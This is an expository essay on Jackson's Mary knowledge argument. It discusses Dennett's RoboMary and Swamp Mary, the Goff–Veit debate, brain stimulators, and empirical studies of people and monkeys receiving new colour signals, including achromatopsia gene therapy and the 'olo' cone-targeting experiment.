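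Philosophers disagree about whether Russellian monism counts as physicalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if it does, at least one form of physicalism survives the knowledge argument. But it adds that a view on which consciousness is as basic as mass sounds more like one the argument was meant to support.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson was an epiphenomenalist in 1982. Michael Watkins objected in 1989 that this conflicted with Jackson's account of Mary. Jackson thought Mary gains knowledge because her experience has a new quale, but if qualia have no effects, the new quale cannot give her that knowledge.

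If the tomato had caused the same activity in Mary's brain but no quale, her vocal cords would have moved in the same way, and she would still have said "So that is what red is like". Jackson would also have written every word of *Epiphenomenal Qualia* even if he had never had qualia.

Yujin Nagasawa has defended Jackson's 1982 position. Jackson claimed only that qualia have no *physical* effects, so a quale could still cause Mary's new knowledge if that knowledge is non-physical. Knowledge of one's own experiences might also not depend on causes in the way other knowledge does. These replies may explain how Mary can know about her qualia, but on Jackson's view qualia still could not cause what she says about them, because speaking is a physical event.

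Jackson suggested in 1982 how behaviour could be evidence of qualia that do not cause it. A football result in one newspaper is good evidence that a rival paper printed it too, because both reports came from the same match, even though neither caused the other. Similarly, one brain process might cause both a quale and a remark about it. However, readers trust the inference about newspapers because they can compare the two papers, and nobody can compare another person's remarks with that person's qualia.

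We should expect a physical explanation of everything people conclude about their experiences, including the conclusion that experiences have no physical explanation. Chalmers calls this general difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment. It seems to arise for any theory on which experience is not physical.

By 1995 Jackson had decided that if qualia had no effects, nobody could know about them, so the knowledge argument had to contain a mistake somewhere. He later concluded that the mistake was the claim that Mary learns a new truth, and attributed it to a false picture of what sensory experience is.

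Jackson's new view was representationalism. On this view, when Mary sees a tomato, her experience represents it as having a certain colour, shape and position, and has no felt quality beyond what it represents and how it represents it. So when Mary says "Seeing red is like *this*", there is nothing suitable for "this" to refer to. If red strikes her as a special quality that physics leaves out, her experience may be representing a property that nothing has, just as a belief can be about fairies although none exist. Jackson concluded that Lewis and Nemirow were right and that Mary gains only abilities. The Encyclopedia describes this step as puzzling, since he could have said instead that her progress was an illusion.

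Crane objects that the knowledge argument succeeds if it works for even one kind of experience. Even if colours as we see them are an illusion, someone who had never felt pain could learn what pain is like, and it is hard to believe that pain is an illusion.

Mary's books represent tomatoes as red, and so does seeing them, so the difference between reading about red and seeing it must lie partly in how seeing represents it. Jackson accepts that experience represents things in a special way and thinks physicalists can explain it. Alter doubts that they can, and thinks it may be possible to restate the knowledge argument for representationalists. In this version, Mary could know every physical fact about how vision represents red and still not know what it is like to represent red in that way.

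Jackson's reason for giving up the knowledge argument seems stronger than his account of where the argument goes wrong. But that reason counts mainly against epiphenomenalism, so someone who finds it convincing could keep the argument and become an interactionist or a Russellian monist.

### Goff and Veit on the blind neuroscientist

The philosophers Philip Goff and Walter Veit had a similar disagreement in February 2026, after Veit published an essay criticising Goff's claim that science cannot fully explain consciousness. Goff replied in the comments, and they argued for five days. In *My Debate With Philip Goff*, published that December, Veit (2026) wrote that he did not think there was a real winner.

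On 18 February Goff asked Veit about a neuroscientist blind from birth. Goff thinks she will never know what it is like to see red, and that science therefore cannot discover everything about the nature of that experience from the outside. He said he was not claiming that people's beliefs about their own experiences are infallible, or that we know what consciousness is like in every creature.

Goff had used the same test in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), where he asked whether a blind neuroscientist could learn what colours are like by reading about predictive processing in the brain. He admitted that he could not prove neuroscience would never close the gap, but called the conviction that it inevitably will a leap of faith.

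Veit answered that a blind neuroscientist could learn *something* about colour experience from the physical processes, and would surely be less clueless than a blind person who had never read the research. He thinks that Donald Griffin and other bat researchers understand what it is like to be a bat much better than most people do. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn a lot about the "quantitative structure" of colour experience, but asked whether she would know the qualitative character of red.

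Veit has good evidence that knowledge of colour comes in degrees, since many blind people know which colours are similar. As with Mary, whether they partly know what red is *like* depends on whether a colour is anything more than its place in a colour space.

Veit also argued that either science does not really explain even things like water, or it sometimes explains what something fundamentally is. If it does so for water, Goff needs a reason to think it could not do so for experience. As a Russellian monist, Goff can accept that science leaves out the inner nature of water too. He would add that red is different because people who see it know something about its nature from the inside. That answer depends on transparency, which a physicalist can reject.

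In *Is consciousness everywhere* (2026), published a month before the exchange, Veit argued that nobody should have expected scientists to solve consciousness after only 50 years, when they do not yet fully understand a single neuron. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks slow progress counts against neuroscience. It is less effective against Goff's question of whether *any* neuroscientific finding could convey to a blind person how red looks.

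Goff told Veit that the scientific description is "missing some information about the nature of consciousness". Howell could agree that the description is incomplete but say that the neuroscientist lacks a way of understanding a physical property. Even if Goff is right that she will never know what red is like, he needs a further argument to show that physicalism is false, and another to show that panpsychism is true.

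## Would stimulating her brain count as conveying the description?

Goff's blind neuroscientist could use her science to build a device that gives her brain the signals it would receive if she were looking at a ripe tomato. If the device worked, she would find out what red looks like. She could not have built it without the physical description, but it is less clear that the description itself would have conveyed what red looks like.

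### Information and recipes

According to a tuning manual, the A above middle C vibrates 440 times a second. Someone who has never heard the note can use this statement as information and work out that the A an octave higher vibrates 880 times a second. They can also use it as a recipe, by filing a steel fork until it vibrates 440 times a second, striking it and listening.

One test of how somebody is using a text is whether they need to understand it. A person following a proof has to understand it themselves. But an engineer could read Mary's books, build the stimulator and fit it to a child who can't read. The child would see red as well as Mary would, so the experience can't depend on the child understanding the description.

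Unlike the child, Mary could also name the colour, because she knows which setting of the device produces the brain activity that tomatoes cause. She could name Marianna's red slide in much the same way. She uses her books both as a recipe for producing the experience and as information for naming it.

A music file is a long list of numbers, and it conveys a song to anyone with a player, although nobody hears the song by reading the numbers. A brain stimulator could convey red to Mary in the same sense. This is compatible with the knowledge argument, which is only that Mary could not have learned what red looks like by reasoning from the physical description.

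In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett gives an example in which both uses work. Somebody tears a Jell-O box in two, and the torn edge is so irregular that the only practical way to detect its shape is to see whether a piece fits the other half. Dennett says the shape is describable in principle but very rich in information. With a long enough list of measurements, Mary could cut a piece of card to fit. She could also calculate, without touching a particular piece, whether it would fit. With red, almost everyone accepts that a description could guide someone in producing the experience. The dispute is over whether red has any equivalent of the calculation.

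### What a stimulator would have to supply

In Jackson's story, Mary might see her first colour on a colour television, and a virtual-reality headset would work just as well. Both depend on her cones, which respond in different proportions to the screen's red, green and blue lights. A person with achromatopsia has only rods, so they would see no change if the headset switched from green to a red of the right brightness. A better screen would not help, because their eyes lack the cones needed to tell the two colours apart.

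A stimulator for this person would have to do the work of the cones and of the cells that compare their signals. A camera with suitable filters could stand in for the cones. One simple way to compare L and M is to divide the difference between the two responses by their sum. For the lights in the yellow match, this gives:

| Light | L | M | (L − M) / (L + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (545 nm) | 53 | 55 | −0.02 |
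| Yellow (580 nm) | 95 | 61 | 0.22 |
| Red (630 nm) | 42 | 6 | 0.75 |

Brightness cancels out of the last column, so its values provide a signal about colour that rods cannot. The device would have to send this signal to the cells that L cones normally excite and M cones suppress, stimulating them strongly for the red light and barely for the green. It would also need a second signal comparing S cones with the other two types, and separate signals for each part of the scene. Real cells weight the cones differently and adapt to the lighting, so an actual device would need a more complicated formula.

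A device that acts further along the visual pathway depends less on the person's eyes but must reproduce the effects of more processing. In the cortex, it would have to produce the activity that normally results from all the earlier comparisons. Mary's completed science includes a description of that activity, which today's science lacks.

The brain must also be able to use the signal. Dennett points out that Jackson takes for granted that Mary's colour system is intact after years without colour. He calls this "a nontrivial empirical assumption", because brains readily reuse idle areas for other functions. In someone born blind, the same pulses might produce a different kind of sensation, or none.

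If Mary's colour system is intact, she may need little equipment to experience colour. She could rub her closed eyes and see coloured patches called phosphenes, or stimulate the colour areas of her cortex with magnetic pulses. She might also dream in colour. But Dennett adds that such methods could produce brain states almost the same as those of a person seeing red, and it might then be hard to say whether she had experienced red.

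### A robot that colours its own images

In the chapter "What RoboMary Knows", Dennett turns Mary into a robot to show how she could work out what red looks like. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a model that normally has colour vision, but her cameras are black-and-white. The rest of her hardware can handle colour. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns everything about how Mark 19s see colour, including the code they all use for a million shades.

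She then writes software to colour her own images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual colour of ripe bananas and puts the right code numbers into the right pixels. She compares the numbers in her registers, the memory that briefly holds the colours of whatever is in front of her, with those in other Mark 19s looking at the same objects, and corrects any differences. When her colour cameras arrive, she turns off the software, opens her eyes and notices no difference, so she has to check that the new cameras are in place.

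This software takes colours from its records, not the light, so it would show RoboMary the blue banana in Dennett's earlier story as yellow. That hardly matters for Dennett's purposes, because she only has to see yellow, not see it on the right object. But her seeing it is a problem, and Dennett asks whether this is cheating, like magnetic stimulation. He allows it at first because RoboMary adds no hardware and so is only using her imagination, as Mary is free to do. But if she fills her own visual registers with the code for yellow, she seems to have built a stimulator out of software.

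Some readers will object that robots have no colour experiences. Dennett replies that on his version of materialism people are robots too, so dismissing the story for this reason assumes that materialism is false. But a physicalist could make the same objection by holding that experience requires a living brain. The objection is still weak, because Dennett could tell the same story about a woman who had learned to control the activity of her own visual cortex.

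### The locked robot

Dennett's second version prevents RoboMary from giving herself colour experiences. Her code uses numbers below 1,000 for shades of grey, and a program that she can't break filters every other value out of her colour system, both when she sees and when she imagines. She responds by building a complete model of herself in spare memory, with its colour system unlocked:

1. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey to her, and records everything this does to her, down to thousands of temporary settings. Dennett calls her total reaction state A.
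2. She finds out how the model reacts when it sees the tomato in colour. This is state B, the state she would have been in without the lock.
3. She notes every difference between A and B.
4. She adjusts her own settings until she is in state B.

B is the state that an experience of red would normally cause. Dennett stresses that it is not itself an experience of red, even an imagined one. He says that once she is in B, she knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that nothing surprises her when her colour system is unlocked.

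This version may not avoid colour experience. The model is a working copy of a robot that, on Dennett's view, has colour experiences because of how its parts function. When the model enters the state of a Mark 19 looking at a tomato, his view seems to imply that the model itself sees red. RoboMary would then be copying the effects of a colour experience that took place in her spare memory. Dennett says she could use the finished model as a spare colour system.

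### Inducing the state or deducing it

Alter objects in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* that RoboMary never deduces what red looks like, but uses her physical knowledge to *induce* in herself a state that amounts to knowing it. Alter and Sven Walter raised this objection to Dennett when his paper was in draft. In the published version (2007), Dennett replied that it relies on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other kinds of "knowledgeable self-enlightenment".

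Alter defends the distinction with an example from geometry. You can learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees by proving it from Euclid's axioms. Or a future neuroscientist could give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer. The device works only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds, so both methods involve the axioms. But you deduce the answer only if you construct the proof.

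This seems right. A proof gives you a reason to accept its conclusion. If the neuroscientist had set the device wrongly, you would have been just as sure that the angles add up to 350 degrees, even after thinking about the axioms for a few seconds.

RoboMary is better informed than the person with the device, because she deduces which state a tomato would put her in and knows that state B goes with red and not with green. But she still puts herself into B, and if she had to do that to find out what red looks like, a full description of B had not conveyed it to her.

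Dennett might say that knowing what red is like means being ready to react in the right ways, and that RoboMary enters B to acquire those reactions. That would explain the last step, but it would bring him close to the ability hypothesis and mean that reasoning alone was not enough.

Dennett also describes Rosemary, Mary's daughter, who has the same scientific knowledge but has always lived among colours. She finds it hard to imagine *not* knowing what red is like. Her difficulty is psychological rather than a gap in her knowledge, and perhaps Mary's difficulty in imagining red is no more significant. Alter answers that the objection concerns RoboMary's method, which involves more than reasoning from physical facts, rather than what she can imagine.

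Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett Still Doesn't Know*, also rejects Dennett's argument, but for a different reason. He thinks it depends entirely on Dennett's view that there is "no fact of the matter" about the nature of an experience. Someone who rejects that view can ask whether state B captures how red really looks, even in a robot whose reactions are all correct, while someone who accepts it will see little point in the question.

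### Swamp Mary

RoboMary reaches state B by hard work. Dennett also describes a character who gets there by luck, an idea he credits to Gabriel Love. Just before Mary leaves her room, lightning rearranges her brain into exactly the state it would have been in if she had seen a red rose. She does not hallucinate a rose, but when she sees a real one a few seconds later, she reacts as if she had seen many. Dennett calls her Swamp Mary, after Donald Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a man. Moran's example of Mary hitting her head works in the same way.

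Such cases predate the Mary thought experiment. In 1966 Peter Unger imagined scientists building a man who is cell-for-cell identical to somebody who knows what red looks like. Later writers imagined surgeons giving the relevant brain structures to a person who has never seen red. Alter thinks it plausible that all these people know what red looks like, and Jackson wrote in 1998 that false memory traces would be enough.

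Their reason is that people who have seen red still know what it looks like when they are neither seeing nor imagining it. At such times the knowledge depends on what their brains have retained, which Swamp Mary's brain also contains.

One might object that a belief true by luck is not knowledge. If the lightning had left Swamp Mary's brain as it would be after seeing grass, she might have been just as confident that she knew how roses look. Alter suggests that theories that tie knowledge to its causes may not suit this kind of knowledge, and notes that the objection may not apply to a change made by skilled surgery. Swamp Mary could also scan her brain and use Mary's complete science to confirm that its new state is the one that red roses cause.

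Richard Brown raises a different doubt in *Swamp Thing About Mary*. A person can know a lot *about* what seeing red is like, for example that it is more like seeing pink than seeing blue. But Brown thinks that to know what it is like *for her*, she must have an experience of red or be able to call one up and identify it. This fits Alter's view fairly well, since an exact duplicate of someone who can picture red should also be able to picture it.

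Alter thinks a person could even have the knowledge while unable to use it. In his example, John has seen red but no other colour, and a brain injury leaves him unable to imagine, recognise or remember it. He recovers in a hospital room that contains nothing red, and can then imagine red but still not green. Alter concludes that John plausibly knew what red looked like throughout. Noam Chomsky had argued similarly about people who lose their language after an injury, since a Spanish speaker who recovers without lessons recovers Spanish, not Chinese. John's recovery shows that something specific to red survived in his brain, though Alter accepts that calling it knowledge may be partly a choice of words.

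Knowing what red is like therefore seems to require being in the right state, and seeing red is only the usual way to get into it. This is awkward for Balog's account of phenomenal concepts, on which thoughts about red depend on earlier thoughts that contained a sample of it, because Swamp Mary has had no such thoughts. Alter uses a distinction from Chalmers to avoid the problem. A *direct* phenomenal concept contains the experience and lasts only as long as it does, while a *standing* concept persists without the experience, partly as a readiness to recognise the quality. Swamp Mary has a standing concept of how red looks but has never had a direct one.

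### Does Swamp Mary refute the knowledge argument?

In *Swamp Mary's Revenge*, Mandik (2008) argues that characters like Swamp Mary undermine the knowledge argument. If Mary learns something when she first sees red, there must be a reason she did not already know it. Mandik thinks the only plausible reason is that nobody can know what red is like without having experienced it, and Swamp Mary is a counterexample.

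Alter replies that the knowledge argument needs only the claim that Mary can't deduce what red is like from physical facts, not the stronger claim that seeing red is the only way to learn this.

Alter describes the argument correctly, but Mandik can still ask why deduction should fail. A possible answer is that knowing what red is like requires a certain brain state, which lightning might produce but reading does not. This would explain both Mary's ignorance and Swamp Mary's knowledge. It suits physicalists well, because they would expect the same if people resembled Lewis's template-making machine. A dualist can accept it too, but would have to add that a person in that brain state knows about something non-physical.

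Another challenge is that the lightning only rearranged Swamp Mary's brain, and Mary can learn every detail of that arrangement from her books. If Swamp Mary's knowledge consists only of that arrangement, it seems that Mary should be able to work out what Swamp Mary knows.

Alter answers that Mary would be as puzzled by Swamp Mary's brain as by anyone else's. She could describe the stored state completely without being able to tell whether it was knowledge of how green looks. Alter adds that even dualists usually think laws of nature connect brain states with experiences, so lightning could give someone non-physical knowledge by rearranging her brain. Alter's reply shows that a dualist can accommodate Swamp Mary, but it provides no new evidence for dualism because it relies on the same judgement about what Mary could deduce.

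### Five ways to find out

Mary has at least five possible ways to find out what red looks like:

| Route | Does a colour experience occur? | Does she infer how red looks? | What follows for the knowledge argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from texts | No | Yes, if this is possible | If she succeeds, the argument fails |
| Imagining with the help of texts | Yes, or something very close to one | No, but she can confirm that she has imagined red | She need not leave the room to find out |
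| Building a stimulator from texts | Yes | No, but she can infer the colour's name | The same as for imagining |
| A lucky change to her brain | No | No | Knowing what red is like does not require having experienced it |
| Seeing a rose | Yes | No, but she can infer the colour's name | This is Jackson's own case, and its meaning is in dispute |

If she could learn what red looks like by reasoning from texts, that would refute the argument outright. Dennett encourages optimism about this by pointing out that a few well-chosen words could tell someone who has never seen or touched a triangle what to expect, and that novelists can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand. He asks why a few billion words could not convey red. The likely answer is that the shorter descriptions combine things the reader already knows, such as straight lines, rivers and moonlight. Similarly, Alter notes that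 someone who has seen red, white and blue separately may be able to deduce what the American flag looks like.

Mandik has a harder case of this kind. Paul Churchland used a theory of colour-comparing cells to predict afterimages in colours that no surface has, such as a yellow as dark as black. Mandik imagines a woman who knows the theory and a man who doesn't. Both have seen all the ordinary colours. Her first such afterimage would surprise her less than his would surprise him. But that could be just because she expected *something* strange, and she already knows what yellow and black look like.

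Dennett thinks imagination raises a serious problem for Jackson. Suppose Mary daydreams for hours until she imagines red, confirms it against her scientific knowledge, and then immediately picks out the red one from three coloured circles in a test. One could say that she found out what red is like without experiencing it, so Jackson was wrong. One could defend Jackson by counting imagining red as experiencing it, but Dennett complains that this makes the whole debate about a definition, because nothing will then count as knowing what red is like unless it also counts as an experience of red.

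Defenders of the argument can admit that Swamp Mary knows what red is like without having experienced it, and still deny that anyone could deduce what red is like. They therefore don't need to decide whether vivid imagining is a kind of experience. The locked RoboMary's case would be similar to Swamp Mary's lucky change, except that RoboMary changes herself deliberately and may have had a colour experience in her spare memory.

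A stimulator requires a small change to the usual wording of the knowledge argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the argument's claims that Mary learns something when she leaves the room. If she has been using a stimulator in her room for a week, that is probably false, because a red rose would look familiar. A defender should say instead that she learned something when she switched the device on. Physicalists could then give the same replies they give about the rose.

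Dennett jokes that Mary deduced what red looks like in a proof of 4,765 steps, and that green then took only another 300. If such a proof exists, a brain stimulator would just save her from working through it; otherwise, she would need the stimulator or something like it. Defenders and critics of the knowledge argument can agree that the device might end her ignorance in either case, and that its success would not show whether the proof exists.

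## What have people seen when given colour signals they never had before?

Since 2015, surgeons have given people with achromatopsia a working copy of the gene their cones lack. If the treatment works, cones that have sent no signals since birth start sending them, and someone who has only ever seen greys receives some of the input that Mary would receive on leaving her room.

### Repairing the cones

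Most people with achromatopsia have a fault in either the *CNGA3* or the *CNGB3* gene. Each codes for part of a channel that cones need to turn light into an electrical signal. In the trials, a surgeon injects a harmless virus carrying a working copy of the gene under the retina of one eye, usually the worse one. Treating only one eye lets researchers compare it with the other afterwards.

The first trial, in Tübingen, treated nine adults aged 24 to 59. *Safety and Vision Outcomes of Subretinal Gene Therapy Targeting Cone Photoreceptors* (Fischer, Michalakis and colleagues, 2020) reports that a year later they could read about three more letters on an eye chart and see fainter contrasts. The results for colour were less clear. The patients' scores on a test of the smallest colour differences they could detect were about a fifth better after six months, but only about a seventh better after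 a year, which was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

The patients also reported better colour vision, but they knew which eye the surgeons had treated and may have been hoping for an improvement. There is better evidence from five of the nine patients, whose pupils began to react normally to coloured lights. This suggests that some cones were responding, but the pupil reacts by reflex, so it does not show that the patients saw anything new. The review *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reports that the benefits were not statistically significant after three years. The trial is still running, and SCGE, a registry of gene therapies, lists its completion date as June 2027.

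Larger trials have also been disappointing. Michaelides, Hirji and colleagues treated 11 adults and 12 children and found no consistent change in any measure after six months, although colour vision improved in six of the 23 (*First-in-Human Gene Therapy Trial of AAV8-hCARp.hCNGB3 in Adults and Children*, 2023). Two further trials treated 55 people between them. *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* reports that neither meaningfully improved sharpness of vision or sensitivity to light.

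Standard eye tests may miss a weak cone signal because rods can provide much of the vision the tests measure. Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, avoided this problem by using pairs of colours that affect rods equally but L and M cones differently. An eye that has only rods cannot see a square in one colour on a background of the other. The researchers tested four children in London, aged 10 to 15, before treatment and 6 to 14 months after it.

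Two of the four children improved until they could find the square at the faintest contrast in the test, as people with normal vision do. When the researchers tested these two children's eyes separately, only the treated eye had improved. The researchers also scanned the children's brains. In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, forming a map of it. Before treatment, cone signals produced no such map in any of the four children. Afterwards, they produced one in the two who had improved, and it lined up with the map from their rods about as well as in some people with normal vision.

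This is strong evidence that a brain can use cone signals after more than ten years without them, but it is little evidence that the children saw colour. They had to say where the square was, which they could have done if it looked to them like a slightly different grey.

### "Glowing" red

McKyton, a neuroscientist in Jerusalem, had helped run a trial in which standard colour tests found no improvement. DeMarco recounts in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that one patient then sent McKyton a photo of a bedspread with red flowers, said it looked "glowing" and asked what colour it was. McKyton told her it was red.

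In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) designed new tests based on reports like this one. They tested three adults and a seven-year-old, each with one treated eye. In one test, the patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of many different brightnesses, so that they could not find it by brightness alone. All four could find a red stripe with the treated eye, and none could with the untreated eye. Two could detect only red, one could also detect yellow, and one could detect red, yellow and cyan.

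In another test, the patients had to find a red circle among grey ones. People with normal colour vision spot it at once, however many grey circles there are, but the patients took longer as the number of circles grew. The tests took place one to three years after treatment, and there was little sign that the patients' brains were adapting to process more colour (Medical Xpress, 2023).

The adults often said they had no words for what they saw. When the researchers pressed them for a description, the adults said that the red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background", according to the researchers' account quoted in ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color*.

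It is hard to say whether this was an experience of colour. The patients' lack of words for it is weak evidence either way, since people with normal vision also struggle to describe red without mentioning other colours or red things. Testing did not support Nordby's impression that some hues looked nearer, but these patients passed their test, so they were seeing a real difference.

The glow may occur because the rods and cones send conflicting signals. Rods hardly respond to red light, while the repaired cones respond to it strongly. People with normal vision see something similar when a patch that looks dark to one eye and light to the other seems to shine. If this is what happened, the patients gained a new visual quality, but perhaps not the one that other people call red. McKyton told DeMarco that nobody yet knew whether the patients could tell colours apart.

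The woman with the bedspread came closest of anyone in these trials to taking the test proposed earlier for someone who has never seen colour. She saw something new and suspected that it was a colour, but could not tell which one. Dennett would expect this, because she did not have Mary's complete knowledge. And if what she saw was not red as others see it, it makes little sense to say she failed to recognise red.

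The most recent results are from London, where Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied seven patients who had received gene therapy between the ages of 8 and 16 (*Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, 2025). Most had new cone signals in the visual cortex and could detect patterns that had been invisible to them. The researchers gave two patients several tests of colour vision, and they differed in how much colour vision they gained and in what they experienced.

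The repaired signal might fall short for several reasons. Cones that have never worked gradually die, so an adult may have few left to repair. Rod signals may overwhelm cone signals at most wavelengths, which would explain why red is the easiest colour to detect. The brain may also be unprepared for cone signals. DeMarco describes a study in which Michael Hoffmann and colleagues scanned 17 people with achromatopsia and 19 without it. In the people with achromatopsia, the part of the visual cortex that normally serves the all-cone centre of the retina was inactive and looked like the cortex of people born blind. In Jerusalem, the child's vision improved more than the adults' did, which suggests that age at treatment matters, though this evidence comes from only one child.

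### Two monkeys with a third pigment

In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues tried a smaller repair on two adult squirrel monkeys that were red-green colour-blind because they had S and M cones but no L pigment. The researchers used a virus to add the gene for the L pigment to some of the monkeys' M cones.

The monkeys had learned to touch a coloured patch among grey dots to get a drink. An animal with two cone types will always confuse some hue with grey, and before treatment Dalton and Sam could not find patches of certain hues. Some months after the injection, they could find all of those patches. Mancuso and colleagues concluded that adding a third pigment is enough to give an adult animal the colour discrimination of one born with three cone types.

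The monkeys may have got better at telling colours apart without seeing any new ones. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* that the study could not show what the monkeys' colour experience was like.

Human cone sensitivities give a rough idea of how this could happen. Ten units of green light at 545 nm and 186 units of red light at 630 nm both produce a response of about 10 in an M cone, so the untreated monkey can't tell them apart. A cone with only the L pigment would respond at about 10 to the green light but about 67 to the red. The treated cones had both pigments, so their responses to the red would fall between about 10 and 67. Because only some cones gained the new pigment, a red patch would cause strong responses scattered among weak ones. The monkey might see speckles in colours it already knew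 and learn to touch anything speckled. Nordby's strips of filter would have worked similarly.

However, L and M cones are also intermixed in a normal human retina, and people see an even red rather than speckles, so the brain can interpret such a pattern as a colour. A monkey's ability to touch the right patch does not show whether a brain that grew up without the pattern can learn to interpret it this way.

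An extra type of cone does not always add a new dimension to colour vision. Some women inherit four types, but *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* reports that most of them do not see more colours, probably because the brain never learns to use the fourth signal separately. This suggests that Jackson's Fred would need an unusual brain as well as an unusual eye.

A person who received the missing pigment could say what red and green looked like afterwards. Nobody has yet had this treatment successfully, and the review *Dyschromatopsia* states that red-green colour blindness in people still has no effective treatment. Researchers are preparing for trials in a rarer condition in which neither L nor M cones work. *Evaluation of Retinal Structure and Visual Function in Blue Cone Monochromacy* tested eight people with the condition to find which measurements would show whether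 adding the L pigment had helped.

### Cataracts removed late

A child born with dense cataracts in both eyes sees almost no detail. In poorer countries, some of these children wait years for an operation. Unlike people with achromatopsia, they have working cones, so their situation might seem closer to Mary's.

They do quite well with colour. In a 2015 study led by McKyton, such children in Ethiopia quickly learned after surgery to pick out the odd item in a display by its colour, size or simple shape. They mostly failed when the difference depended on shading or on one object partly hiding another. Marin Vogelsang and colleagues reported in 2024 that children in India who were treated late were much worse at recognising pictures when the colour was removed, while children with normal sight did about as well without it. The late-treated children seemed to rely on colour more than other children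 do.

Cataracts, however, let colour through. A cataract scatters light like frosted glass, so a child looking towards a red cloth may see a reddish blur. The children's cones have been sending different signals for different colours since birth, so the children may have known what some colours looked like before the operation.

In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described a patient, a boy of about 13, who could tell black, white and scarlet apart in strong light before his operation. When the boy first saw these colours clearly, he did not recognise them as the ones he had known by those names. He thought scarlet the most beautiful of all colours, and black made him uneasy.

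This single case is almost 300 years old, and the boy had much else to get used to. But it is relevant to Mary because he had already seen the colours faintly and knew their names, yet still could not match the two. Mary would know far more that could help her name a colour, but she would not have even a faint experience of it to compare with what she saw.

### Signals sent straight to the brain

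An electrode on the visual cortex can make a blind person see spots of light, called phosphenes. Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin showed this in 1968 with a woman who had lost her sight as an adult. In 1996 Edward Schmidt and colleagues used much finer electrodes in a woman who had been blind for 22 years. The phosphenes were often coloured when the current was just strong enough to produce them, but turned white, greyish or yellowish as it increased.

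These results show that someone can see colour without any signal from the eye. But both women had once had normal sight, so the electrodes were stimulating brains that had already learned to see. We can infer from their experiences what a stimulator might do for Mary's daughter Rosemary, who grew up among colours, but not what it would do for Mary.

There is much less evidence about people blind from birth, partly because trials of cortical implants have generally recruited people who used to see. In 2006 Ron Kupers and colleagues trained people who had been blind from early life to use a device that turns images into patterns of tingling on the tongue. When the researchers then stimulated the participants' visual cortex magnetically through the skull, some of the blind participants felt tingling on the tongue, while sighted people who had the same training saw phosphenes.

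A pulse to the same brain region can therefore cause a visual experience in one person and a feeling of touch in another. If Mary were blind from birth, her books would have to describe her own brain as well as an ordinary one, and there might be no stimulator settings that work for her. A Mary who had always seen greys would have a better chance, because her visual cortex would at least have processed signals from her eyes.

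### Aiming light at single cones

Fong and colleagues gave people with normal colour vision a signal that no ordinary light can produce, whereas the experiments described above repaired or bypassed a damaged visual system. Because cone sensitivities overlap, any ordinary light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones. In theory, light that reaches only M cones would produce a colour nobody has seen before. The researchers called this colour "olo" and their method Oz.

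They began by mapping between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in a small patch of each person's retina. They identified each cone as L, M or S by using a sensitive scanner to detect the very slight change that light causes in it. During the experiment, the equipment tracked the patch with nearly invisible infrared light, because the eye keeps making tiny movements even when a person stares at one point. A computer worked out where each cone had moved, and a laser fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of light a second at the chosen cones.

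The participant looked at a fixed point and saw a coloured square slightly to one side of it. The square was a little under one degree across, about the width of a fingertip at arm's length. The researchers used only green laser light at 543 nm, but could make the square look orange, yellow, green or blue-green by changing which cones the light hit.

A lot of the light missed. From their results, Fong and colleagues estimated that only a third of the light that cones absorbed went into the intended cone, while two-thirds went into its neighbours. A rough calculation based on their model shows why the method still worked. Take 100 cones in the proportions they found in two participants, 62 L, 30 M and 8 S, and aim 100 units of light at each M cone:

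| | Average light per L cone | Average light per M cone |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect aim | 0 | 100 |
| Two-thirds of the light leaks | 20 | 53 |
| Every pulse lands on a random cone | 30 | 30 |

L and M cones are about equally sensitive at 543 nm, and S cones barely respond, so the L and M responses are roughly proportional to these numbers. With the leak, M cones respond more than two and a half times as strongly as L cones. This is well short of pure olo but still far from the equal responses the laser normally causes.

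The bottom row of the table shows the control condition, in which the researchers shifted each pulse about two cones away from its target in randomly chosen trials. The total amount of light was the same, but the square took on the laser's ordinary colour. Participants could also tell which way a red line on an olo background was tilted, but with the shifted pulses they could only guess. The colours therefore depended on which cones the light reached and not on some other feature of the equipment.

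### Why olo needed white

Five people made 222 colour matches in total. Three of them were co-authors of the paper, though they did not know which condition they were seeing. In the most important matches, olo and a comparison light appeared in turn in the same place, and the participant adjusted the comparison until the two looked alike. The comparison light was nearly a single wavelength. Such lights are the most saturated people can normally see, meaning they look the least mixed with white or grey.

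All the participants had to add white to olo before they could match it to the comparison light. They could have matched an ordinary colour by choosing the right wavelength and perhaps adding some white to the comparison light. White light excites all three types of cone, so it makes their responses more equal. If it adds 40 units to each type in the example with the leak, the L response rises from 20 to 60 and the M response from 53 to 93. M cones then respond only about one and a half times as strongly as L cones. With enough white, the responses are so close to those produced by an ordinary light that the two match.

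This diluted olo matched light with wavelengths between 501 and 512 nm, which looks teal. Participants compared the two colours directly, so the result doesn't depend on knowing anyone's exact cone sensitivities. If even the purest teal looked washed out next to olo, olo lay outside the range of ordinary colours.

Participants called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". They always rated its saturation 4, the highest score, compared with an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength lights of similar hue.

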